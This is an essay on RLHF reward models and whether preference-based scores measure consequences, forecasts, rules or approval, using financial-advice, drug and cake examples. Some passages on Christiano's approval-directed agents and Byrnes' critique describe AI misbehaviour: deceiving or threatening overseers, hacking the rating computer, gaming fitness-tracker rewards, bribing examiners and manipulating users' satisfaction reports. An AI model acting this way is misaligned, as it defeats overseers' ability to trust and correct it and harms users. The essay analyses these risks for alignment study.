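# Does preference-based reward in language-model training score consequences?

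## How a response gets its score, and four things the score could measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Raters compare responses and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the language model so that the second network scores its responses highly. The method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3 and then to ChatGPT, which made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now places it as one stage of "post-training", alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

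This process produces a preference-based reward, a training score derived from judgements of which response is better. For a response that gives advice, the score could measure whether the advice turns out well, looks likely to turn out well, follows a sound rule, or strikes its reader as honest and well meant. Advice can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone who describes training as selecting a model by its consequences assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the score measures the first, and whether that is true depends on what goes into the score.

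### From two responses to one number

Suppose a user has $10,000 in savings and a $10,000 debt at 20% interest, and asks whether to pay off the debt or buy stock in a single company. That message is the prompt, x. The language model being trained, which researchers call the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing responses, writes two replies. Response A recommends paying off the debt, and response B recommends buying the stock. A rater reads both and chooses A.

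No team could pay people to judge every response that a policy writes during training. Developers therefore collect a stock of such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Write r(x, y) for the number it assigns to response y after prompt x, or r(A) and r(B) for short. The fitting rests on a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

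P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

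For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 50 to every score would not change the model's predictions.

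A gap of 1 in r means that raters would choose A about 73 times in 100. It doesn't measure how many dollars better off A would leave the user. Advice that saves someone $2,000 and advice that saves someone $20 can outscore their alternatives by the same margin if raters are equally sure about both.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3 and is the best-known early example of preference-based training on a broad range of tasks. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they had learned from, and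 70% of those made by other raters.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Because the score r only approximates what raters want, maximising it without limit ends up exploiting its errors, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The score is therefore a prediction of what a rater would have preferred, and in most cases no rater ever reads the response.

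Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the recorded pairs. Each data point is still a prompt, two texts and a choice between them.

A model can also replace the human rater. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a sentiment classifier in place of human labels. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the current practice of having a language model rank the responses, sometimes by applying a written set of principles called a constitution. The steps after the ranking stay the same.

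### The episode ends with the response

The function r takes only a prompt and a response as inputs, so what the user does next does not affect the score. If the user follows response B, r(B) is the same whether the share price rises sharply or the company goes bankrupt.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward can depend on what happens after an action. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that switches the heater on, which warms the room, and then acts again at the new temperature. Its reward depends on the temperatures the room reaches. In standard RLHF, the response does not affect what comes next, because the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the policy wrote. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", a term taken from the slot machine, because the policy gives one response, receives one reward, and the episode ends. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert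 and Calandra, 2023) describes the same arrangement, in which the full response counts as one action and no further action follows for that prompt.

Training for simulated robots in 2017 tied reward more closely to consequences. Raters compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent moving, and the agent learned to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over many steps. Training therefore took account of moves that would reduce its reward much later. The clips also showed raters some of the results of the agent's actions, whereas a rater comparing two pieces of financial advice doesn't see what happens when someone follows them.

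Even in a conversation with several turns, a user's complaint about the first answer doesn't affect that answer's score. The rater sees the complaint as part of the prompt for the second answer, so it can change the second answer's score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that treating every turn as its own bandit problem amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. (Lambert gives γ as 1, but that figure applies to the word fragments inside a single response, not to successive turns.) Knox and colleagues call the choice of 0 unexplained, because a reward function for a task with many steps is supposed to add up over the whole task. They prefer to read r as an advantage, a measure of how far a response falls short of the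 best one available.

This describes how the score is calculated, but the rater may still have been thinking about the future. If they picked response A because they expected the share to fall, the score reflects consequences indirectly, through the rater's expectations. Moral philosophers have long debated the difference between actual and expected consequences, and their terms are useful here.

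### Actual consequences, expected consequences and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. This definition includes even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, because that theory makes rightness depend only on consequences. Similarly, showing that a training score depends on consequences does not show that it depends on good ones.

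Rule-based ethics, or deontology, judges a choice by whether it conforms to a norm. In its most familiar versions, some choices are forbidden however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the case of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for organs. If the only relevant results are five lives saved and one lost, consequentialism requires the killing, while deontology forbids it without comparing the number of lives.

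Consequentialists also disagree about whether the consequences that matter are the ones that actually occur or the ones that it was reasonable to expect. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* gives an example. A doctor, Bob, can use a procedure that always causes ten minutes of pain, or one that causes no pain nine times in ten and twenty minutes of pain otherwise. Bob chooses the second because its expected pain is two minutes, but the patient turns out to be the unlucky one in ten. Bob chose the worse procedure if we judge by actual consequences, but the correct one if we judge by expected consequences.

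When we apply these ideas from ethics to training, the expectation that matters belongs to the rater, who did not write the response and may know less about its subject than the model does. "Consequence" also needs a narrow meaning, which is something that happens in the world after a response and because of it. The final line of a worked sum, right or wrong, is not a consequence because it is part of the response.

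Rules can also be based on consequences. Some philosophers judge rules by their results and individual acts by the rules. A company might likewise forbid its model to recommend individual stocks because such tips mostly lose people money. It would then judge each response only by whether it followed the rule.

### Four kinds of score

A score's kind shows in what moves it. Hold everything fixed except one thing, change that thing, and see whether the score changes.

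A **realised-consequence score** depends on what happens after the response. Suppose the share rises in one case and falls in another, while the response, the rater's beliefs and the rulebook stay the same. If the two cases get different scores, the score is of this kind. A reward model fitted to judgements made before anyone acts cannot pass this test, because r(x, y) is the same in both cases.

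A **forecast score** changes with what the rater expects to happen. One test is to show the rater an analyst's report that changes their estimate of the share's chances, while the response and the company's real prospects stay the same. If the rating changes, it depends on a forecast. The reward model itself will not change until someone refits it to new comparisons from raters with the new expectation. A forecast score need not be accurate. Forecasting can also be too hard for raters. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful" for evaluation, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about more specific features, such as sexual or violent content.

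One can test for a **rule score** by changing whether the response fits a stated principle without changing anyone's view of the likely results. One way is to rewrite the response, and another is to remove the principle from the list.

Last, an **approval score** depends on the rater's attitude to the response itself, or to the intent it seems to express. Intent is easy to confuse with forecast, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from prediction, risk and cause. People can kill without intending to, or intend to kill and fail. An adviser can foresee some clients' losses without intending them. Raters see only text, so they can judge only the response's apparent intent. This differs from the user's intent, which the InstructGPT raters had to infer from the prompt to identify the task.

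A single choice may pass more than one of these tests. A rater can dislike the share tip both because it will probably lose money and because it breaks a rule, and the reward model combines both reasons into one number. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things compressed into that number. So a score will often be mostly one kind with some of another, and identifying the mix takes evidence about what raters respond to.

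Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply independent evidence about some fact, or decide on their own authority as representatives of the public. These roles differ in whose standard the raters apply, but none of them settles what the score measures. For example, a rater who tries to judge as the designers would might be forecasting as they would, applying their rule, or imitating their taste.

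### The debt or the share

The figures for the user with $10,000 are all relative to leaving the money idle for a year. Clearing the debt saves $2,000 in interest. The share has a 10% chance of gaining $15,000 and a 90% chance of losing $5,000. Its expected result is 0.1 × $15,000 − 0.9 × $5,000 = −$3,000, but in this example it rises.

| What the score depends on | A: clear the debt | B: buy the share | Higher score |
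|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (the share rose) | +$2,000 | +$15,000 | B |
| Forecast, with the chance of a rise put at 10% | +$2,000 | −$3,000 | A |
| Forecast, with the chance of a rise put at 60% | +$2,000 | +$7,000 | B |
| Rule: do not recommend single shares | keeps it | breaks it | A |
| Apparent intent | depends on the wording | depends on the wording | either |

The realised-consequence score and the accurate forecast are both correct, but they disagree because the share was a bad bet that paid off by luck. Over many such users, with shares that rise and fall independently, the two would agree, since buyers would lose $3,000 on average and those who cleared their debts would save $2,000.

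Now suppose that response B is worded so confidently that the rater comes to believe in a 60% chance. The expected result becomes 0.6 × $15,000 − 0.4 × $5,000 = +$7,000, and the rater prefers B. The tipping point is 35%, where the share's expected gain equals the $2,000 from the debt. Any argument that raises the rater's estimate above 35% reverses the score, even if the company's prospects stay the same. The misled rater and the realised-consequence score now agree on B, but one such agreement is weak evidence that a rating tracks consequences.

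The rule puts A ahead in every version of the story, even one in which the true chance is 60% and the share is the better bet by $5,000. Under this rule, the score of this response does not depend on the odds. Someone who wrote the rule to protect users from losses might regret that, and could change the rule.

A rater who judges apparent intent looks mostly at the wording and whose interests it seems to serve. Two versions of response B could recommend the same purchase. One might state the odds, warn that the user could lose half the money, and ask whether they could bear that. The other might call the share a sure thing and urge the user to buy before the weekend. If the rater marks the second version down because a hurried user is more likely to follow it and lose money, the rater is again forecasting consequences. Approval can be isolated by telling the rater to assume that the user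 will buy the share whichever version they read. A rater who still marks the sales pitch down is responding to its apparent intent, and has no reason to revise the mark a year later, when the share has more than doubled.

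## The view that raters score expected consequences

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, later led the OpenAI team that applied the method to language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains the reasoning behind that work. In what he considers the simplest plausible approach to alignment, people evaluate a model's actions "based on how much we expect to like their consequences", perhaps with help from AI systems, and developers train the model to produce the actions that people rate highly. The alternatives he considers include writing down a formula for what humans value or a formal definition of a system that stays correctable. Without either of these, evaluators can still think about where an action would lead and say how much they would like that.

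On this account, a preference-based reward scores the consequences a rater forecasts, and the weaknesses Christiano names are weaknesses of forecasting. Consequences are hard to evaluate. Raters also have little chance of estimating during training how likely a model is to behave well until it can do serious damage too quickly for anyone to correct. Consistent with this account, Christiano suggests giving judges better tools for questions whose results people can't easily judge.

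Christiano is describing a strategy, though, and reports no observations of raters at work. What a method's inventor wants raters to do is only weak evidence about what hired contractors do. (Christiano has also written about approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly, and that idea suits a different reading of the score.)

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds the forecast into the mathematics. It calls human feedback "inherently prospective and counterfactual", meaning that raters look ahead and compare a response with what the model could have written instead. It therefore scores responses by regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. For the user with $10,000, paying off the debt has an expected gain of $2,000 and buying the share has an expected loss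 of $3,000, so the regret of recommending the share is $5,000. It is still $5,000 if the share then goes up, because regret here is calculated from expected totals, not from what actually happens.

One can adopt that interpretation of feedback without checking whether raters think that way. Knox and colleagues come closer to a claim about raters. They study short clips of an agent's behaviour and say that people's preferences rarely ignore the value of the situation in which a clip ends. Suppose two clips show a car covering the same distance, and one stops with the car pointed at a wall. A rater who prefers the other clip is considering what would happen after the recording ends. But Knox and colleagues offer this as a belief, and they accept that regret does not describe everyone's preferences. They also call for research on how to get people to conform to a chosen model of preference,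 which would be unnecessary if all raters already forecast consequences. Raters also have much less information for predicting the consequences of a paragraph of advice than for predicting what will happen to a car heading for a wall.

### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean

Another argument for the forecast view starts from the question raters answer, which is typically which response is more helpful or less harmful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that in many settings, helpfulness and harmfulness depend on what happens after a user reads the output and makes decisions based on it, so they are not intrinsic properties of the output.

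A rater who judges whether a message is helpful before anyone acts on it must take some view of what will come of it. Suppose a message tells a user with a burst pipe to close the valve under the kitchen sink. This helps if the main valve is there, but a user whose valve is in the basement loses ten minutes while the water rises. The text is the same in both cases, so the text alone can't make it helpful. The InstructGPT instructions include a question about likely consequences. When outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask which was "more likely to cause harm to an end user".

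This view covers much of what raters judge, but not all of it. The same instructions ask for truthful outputs, and a wrong date is an error even if nobody relies on it. Some outputs are also meant only to be read and enjoyed. A rater who enjoys a story about a wise frog has already had the experience the story is meant to produce, and needs to predict only that the user will enjoy it too.

People can also apply a word about effects without thinking about effects. "Poisonous" is such a word, yet a forager might sort mushrooms by the colour of their gills and never think about anyone falling ill. The forager is still forecasting in a sense, because calling a mushroom poisonous commits the forager to the claim that eating it would make someone sick. A forager who cared about poison would stop throwing out the white-gilled mushrooms in this wood after learning they were safe, while one who kept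 throwing them out would be following a rule about gills.

A rater who marks down every medical answer that lacks a warning could be like either forager. The argument from meaning shows what raters commit themselves to when they sincerely call a response helpful, but not that they would change their rating if they learned that the response helps nobody.

### Judging a choice by what one could expect

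If every rater forecasts consequences, many consequentialists would call the resulting score consequentialist, though a critic might object that it doesn't measure any actual consequences. Their best-known example comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a numerical version of it.

Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill has no way of telling which. Give a complete cure a value of +100, partial relief +90 and death −100, and treat B and C as equally likely to be the cure. The drugs' expected values are then:

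EU(A) = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90

EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best. If she prescribed B and it happened to be the cure, we would still blame her. She can't follow the instruction to prescribe whichever drug will in fact cure the patient, because she doesn't know which one that is. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes the principle behind Jackson's verdict, that when we act we must use "what is available to us at the time". Jackson called the resulting theory decision-theoretic consequentialism. It takes probabilities from the agent's beliefs and values from a consequentialist ranking of outcomes.

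Developers who train a language model are in something like Jill's position, because they need a score now and the results of the advice may take a year to arrive. Suppose one response recommends A and another recommends B. If developers scored the responses by what happened to a single patient, B would come out ahead half the time, at 100 against 90. A rater who prefers A every time, without seeing any results, is doing what Jackson would want.

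The example also rules out choosing whatever is most likely to turn out best. That rule would favor drug B, which has a 50% chance of being the best drug, over drug A, which has none. The InstructGPT question about harm has a similar flaw if raters take it literally, because an answer with a 5% chance of causing a rash is "more likely to cause harm" than one with a 1% chance of causing a death. To forecast as Jackson's argument requires, a rater has to weigh how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

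Some consequentialists do judge acts by their actual results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but add that she was blameless. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton distinguishes two ideas that this dispute tends to confuse. Objective consequentialism is a standard on which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is a way of deciding, in which a person facing a choice tries to work out which act would do the most good and then tries to do it. Someone can accept the standard and still doubt that constant calculation is the best way to meet it.

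Railton states the standard in terms of actual outcomes, but remarks in a note that his main arguments would also work with expected value. *A Consequentialist Distinction Between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* (2008) offers a compromise in which we ought to do what has the best actual results and ought to *try* to do what has the best expected ones. So even someone who insists on actual results can use forecasts. For Jackson, a well-made forecast score measures what makes advice right, while for someone who accepts Railton's objective standard, it measures a substitute and is worth using only if it leads to good results.

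The parallel with Jill is weaker in that she both forecasts and acts, whereas in RLHF the policy writes the response and the rater forecasts its consequences. According to the encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty, we may sometimes want to use the evaluator's beliefs instead of the agent's. But Jackson relied on beliefs because the person acting has nothing else to go on, and that reason does not apply to a rater, who may lack information that is in the policy's training data. Suppose those data include a clinical trial, unknown to the rater, showing that B is the cure. A response recommending B would be worth 100 to the patient, but the rater values it at 0, prefers the response recommending A, and so pushes the policy away from the better advice.

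Carelessness causes a similar problem. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism imagines a father who feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten. He did nothing wrong if only the consequences he foresaw matter, but he did if foreseeable ones matter, because he could easily have looked. A recorded preference reflects only what the rater foresaw, so a developer who wants it to reflect the foreseeable consequences needs raters who look carefully.

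### What would count against the view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that some philosophers think any plausible moral theory could be rewritten as a form of consequentialism. If they are right, it adds, calling a theory consequentialist means little. The forecast view likewise has no content unless some possible finding would count against it. When a rater prefers the politer of two replies, for example, someone can always say that the rater expected rudeness to upset the user.

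The view is correct only if raters forecast consequences. A study could test this by telling some raters that the user is about to act on the response, and others that the user will delete it unread. An unread response does nothing for the user, so raters who forecast consequences should call any two unread responses a tie. If both groups had the same preferences, that would be evidence that raters judge the text itself.

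A defender could reply that the raters ignored the story and pictured an ordinary reader. It would therefore help to have raters write down what they expect to happen alongside each rating. It would count against the forecast view if a longer or more confident answer got higher ratings without a change in the written predictions, or if the predictions changed and the ratings did not.

The view also needs forecasts that the response has not distorted. This condition takes some care to state, since a rater can hardly forecast the effects of a text without reading it. Liang and colleagues give a precise version. They define a person's foresight value as

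V = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(z)

Here z is the person's state of mind after reading the response, b(z) is what they then believe about the state of the world, and U(s) is the benefit they can expect if the world is in state s. Because z depends on the response, b(z) can too. Liang and colleagues require that the response affect the predicted future only through what the user does next, without changing anyone's prediction of how a given action would turn out.

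If a sales pitch for the single share makes the user more likely to buy it, the rater should take that into account, since it is a real effect of the response. But the pitch breaks the requirement if it also makes the rater more optimistic about the company, as the confidently worded response B did.

Read strictly, the requirement excludes too much, because it rules out a response that improves the rater's prediction about drug B by citing the clinical trial. But training rewards a raised expectation whether or not the facts support it, and a response that can depart from the facts has more ways to raise one. To detect unsupported expectations, researchers could compare the rater's prediction with that of an equally informed person who knows what the response recommends but has not read its wording. They could also check whether the gap between expected and actual benefit widens during training.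 Liang and colleagues found such a gap in simulated shopping conversations, where satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' true benefit fell, although a language model stood in for the human judges.

If raters don't forecast consequences, the view is false. If they do, but responses distort their forecasts, the view still describes the score correctly, but Jackson's argument no longer supports it. In Jackson's example, the odds on drug B stay at 50% when Jill examines it, whereas reading a response can change a rater's estimate of the odds.

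### Forecasts made in seconds

A rater who reads two answers and picks one within seconds does not seem to be calculating expected value. The rater may be choosing on impression alone.

Jackson answered a similar worry about people who act without deliberating by saying that "spontaneous action is not action without belief". They have beliefs about what will happen but don't stop to review them. Railton points out that in an emergency the best outcome may depend on acting too fast to deliberate, so a person who cares about results has reason to develop quick dispositions in advance. He denies that these are mere reflexes. A plumber who glances at the message about the valve and says that it will flood the kitchen has made a forecast, and probably a good one. It would still be a forecast even if the plumber were often wrong about such things.

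So neither speed nor error is a serious objection. But this defence works only for impressions that rest on beliefs about results, and Jackson's theory makes it easy to credit people with such beliefs. On Heydari Fard's reading, a decision is justified if an observer could describe it afterwards as fitting the person's beliefs and the right desires, whatever the person was thinking. That test may be reasonable for deciding whom to blame, but it is far too generous for finding out what a rating measures, because an imaginative observer could describe almost any snap judgement as a forecast.

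Consequentialists also have a reason to tell raters not to forecast. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people should avoid calculating utilities in most situations because they are so likely to miscalculate. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism compares this to investing, where total return makes an investment good but buying an index fund may still be the best way to choose one. A developer who thinks raters forecast poorly could likewise ask them to check for features they can see on the page, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they dropped their question about potential harm. The developer's reasons could be entirely about consequences, but the raters would still be applying a checklist, and their scores would stay the same even if they came to expect different results.

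## The view that raters judge the response itself, apart from its consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton criticise developers for typically training language models on "human prejudgement", in which an expert looks at a response and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several. The expert judges responses "in absence of their consequences", so the reward doesn't measure what the response did. Silver and Sutton compare this to an experienced baker judging a cake recipe by reading it, instead of someone baking the cake and tasting it.

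Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, meaning rewards that come from the world. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. A person can also supply a grounded reward by reporting a consequence, such as that a cake was tasty or a headache has eased. Silver and Sutton object only to having experts score a response, such as a cake recipe, before anyone has tried it.

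Suppose a policy proposes a chocolate cake made with mayonnaise, which is mostly oil and egg and makes the cake moist. A rater who finds the idea disgusting prefers an ordinary recipe. Training then makes the policy less likely to suggest mayonnaise, and because nobody bakes either cake, nothing corrects the rater's mistake. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on performance, since the agent can't discover strategies its raters don't appreciate. By contrast, AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

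The ceiling set by raters' judgement depends on what they can recognise as good, which may be more than they could produce. Someone who would never have thought of using mayonnaise may understand why it works once the recipe explains it. The ceiling matters most when a good idea looks bad to raters even after it is explained.

"In absence of their consequences" could mean that raters haven't seen the consequences or that they don't think about them. The ceiling argument depends only on raters not having seen them. The rater who rejected the mayonnaise was thinking about how the cake would taste, but predicted it wrongly. Elsewhere in the essay, Silver and Sutton themselves treat raters as forecasters when they write that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by "invoking human experts in place of machine-estimated values". A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a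 situation, so an expert who replaces one is estimating future results. Unlike AlphaZero, which could check its estimates against the results of its games, the rater never finds out how the cake tasted.

Sutton makes a broader criticism in a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, arguing that a language model gets no feedback about the right thing to say because nothing in its set-up defines one. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever gets reward. Sutton's criticism is fair for a model trained only to imitate text, but RLHF does define a right thing to say, which is whatever the reward model scores highest. Sutton makes a better objection to RLHF later in the interview, when Patel brings up models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replies that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned",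 which means learning the consequences of what one does. A reward model fitted to prejudgements doesn't supply those consequences.

### Actions and outcomes

*Where do you get your capabilities from?*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release, reaches a similar conclusion while asking how AI systems become able to do useful things. One way, which the post calls consequentialism, is to consider what would follow from various options and search for one that works. The post uses the word for a method of finding good options, not for a view about right and wrong. It calls reinforcement learning "a consequentialist problem statement", and accepts that RLHF therefore falls under consequentialism too.

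But the post finds little direct consequentialism in ChatGPT's training. If the model suggested something harmful, the raters recognized the harm by reasoning about the suggestion, not by trying it. The post compares them to programmers, who use their own abilities to decide what a computer should do. On this account, the training drew on the raters' thinking, which nobody tested by acting on the model's advice.

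Developers can instead connect an AI to the world or to a simulator, let it act, and ask people to judge what happened. In 2017, for example, raters compared clips of the simulated robots. A rater who couldn't interpret a list of motor commands could easily see that a robot had fallen over. The post's key distinction is between evaluating actions and evaluating outcomes or trajectories, where a trajectory is the course of events that the actions produce.

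A rater can read a program and approve of it, or someone can run it and see whether it works. Silver and Sutton report that coding models have increasingly learned from running their code. Testing financial or medical advice in the same way would mean waiting for a user to follow it and seeing what happens.

A rater who evaluates an action may still be thinking about its outcome. The post itself says that raters marked down harmful suggestions because they predicted harm, so theirs is a forecast score. The post is also inconsistent about how much prediction counts. It discusses a method in which a language model checks responses against written principles, and says that the model's ability to recognise harm lets training avoid harmful proposals "consequentialistically". But the language model doesn't try out the advice either. If its prediction of harm is enough for consequentialism, a human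 rater's should be too. The post's distinction is still useful for separating results that a rater imagines from results that the world or a simulator produces.

### An agent that seeks approval

Silver and Sutton treat judging actions in advance as a weakness. Christiano, some years before ChatGPT, proposed it as a safety measure. Imagine an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, he chooses the action a with the highest value of

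E[R(a)]

where R(a) is the rating Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length, and E is the average over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever it expected to achieve its goal.

Suppose Arthur and Hugh are playing chess, and Arthur sees that sacrificing the queen wins in twelve moves. If Hugh would call the sacrifice a blunder even after long thought, Arthur doesn't play it. His decisions can be only as good as the weaker player allows. Silver and Sutton complain about much the same limit, which Christiano accepted in exchange for an agent that would be easier to correct.

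An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would change the goal. Christiano expected mistakes in an approval-directed agent to be milder. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, does a half-hearted job, and Hugh is likely to notice. If Hugh wants to change Arthur's design, he can approve of the change, and Arthur will help make it. Arthur can also stop and consult Hugh, if Hugh would rate that most highly. But Christiano worried that a very capable agent might find unwanted ways of getting approval, such as deceiving or threatening the overseer or breaking into the computer that records the ratings.

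Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's proposal, could in principle rate outcomes instead of actions. But an action's effects have no natural end, so he would have to be able to judge the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought this was impractical and more than near-future agents would need. He suggested starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together. In a later version of the proposal, the agent sends a small fraction of its actions to a human operator, who scores each one from −1 to 1 with as much help from AI assistants as necessary. With good enough assistants, the operator might come to appreciate a move like the queen sacrifice in chess, so the limit that the operator's judgment sets on the agents' performance could rise as they improve.

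Christiano also says that Hugh should give a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences. If Hugh follows this advice, the approval that Arthur seeks is a forecast of consequences.

As with Jill's three drugs, the forecast also has to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a crossing in which the bridge collapses 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur takes the detour because its rating is higher.

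Comparisons between pairs of responses can go wrong in the same way. If 100 bridges look identical in the prompt but raters know which one is unsound, they will choose crossing for the other 99 and reject it for that one. Their choices don't record that crossing the unsound bridge kills someone.

### When someone judges, and what they judge

The complaint about prejudgement and the idea of approval both make it easy to confuse when a judgement is made with what it is about. In the cake example, all four combinations of timing and content are possible.

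| | About the recipe | About the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Before baking | An editor likes the clear instructions | A baker expects it to be dry |
| After eating | A guest praises the instructions, though the cake was dry | A guest says the cake was dry |

Silver and Sutton's argument applies equally to an editor who judges how a recipe is written and a baker who predicts how the cake will taste, because neither has tasted the cake. So it gives no reason to think that raters are more like the editor than the baker. Ratings collected after people have eaten the cake aren't guaranteed to be judgements of the cake either, since a guest can still rate the instructions.

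If Hugh follows Christiano's advice, his approval fits the expected-consequence view, because his rating changes only when his expectations do. Arthur still behaves differently from a goal-directed agent, which would sacrifice the queen, because Arthur acts on Hugh's forecast of whether a move will help win the game, while the goal-directed agent acts on its own.

Hugh might not follow the advice, though. He might approve of an action because it was honest, because Arthur asked permission first, or because he liked how Arthur described it. If he held to these reasons whatever he expected to happen, his approval of the action would not be just a forecast of its consequences.

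The earlier test for approval, in which raters assume that the user will buy the share after reading either pitch, also works for recipes. Researchers could tell raters that a tasting panel couldn't distinguish the two finished cakes and that home cooks managed both recipes equally well, then see whether the raters still preferred one recipe.

Neither Silver and Sutton nor the forum post reports a test like this. Both make a good case that raters usually judge a response before any consequences occur. The stronger claim, that raters judge the response without regard to its consequences, needs evidence about what changes their ratings.

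### Rewards that come from the world

If the problem with prejudgement is that raters score a response without seeing its consequences, the obvious remedy is to reward the consequences. Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent then learns by trying to increase that reward. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, which changes how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from the world.

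Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but argues that the plan in "The Era of Experience" would produce agents indifferent to human welfare. If the reward counts steps registered by a fitness tracker, an agent could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Both rewards score realised consequences of the agent's actions, but they measure the wrong consequences.

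Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes doesn't think the second level helps either. If the network can choose any mixture of 100 measurements, but every mixture rewards some dangerous behaviour, it will choose a dangerous one however cleverly it selects. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from the same year, Byrnes attributes such failures to developers writing these agents' reward functions in code, not in natural language. A person who hears "improve my fitness" knows that a paint shaker doesn't count, but a step counter would record the shaking as steps.

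Silver and Sutton could reply that they never promised a finished solution, since they write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that learning from experience will increase some risks. They claim that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, as managers change a target when they see staff gaming it. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the reward could change long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also expect such agents to improve more slowly because real-world trials take time, which would leave more time for corrections. They could point out that human raters can be manipulated too, as the confident pitch for the single share showed, so going back to prejudgement would not remove the problem.

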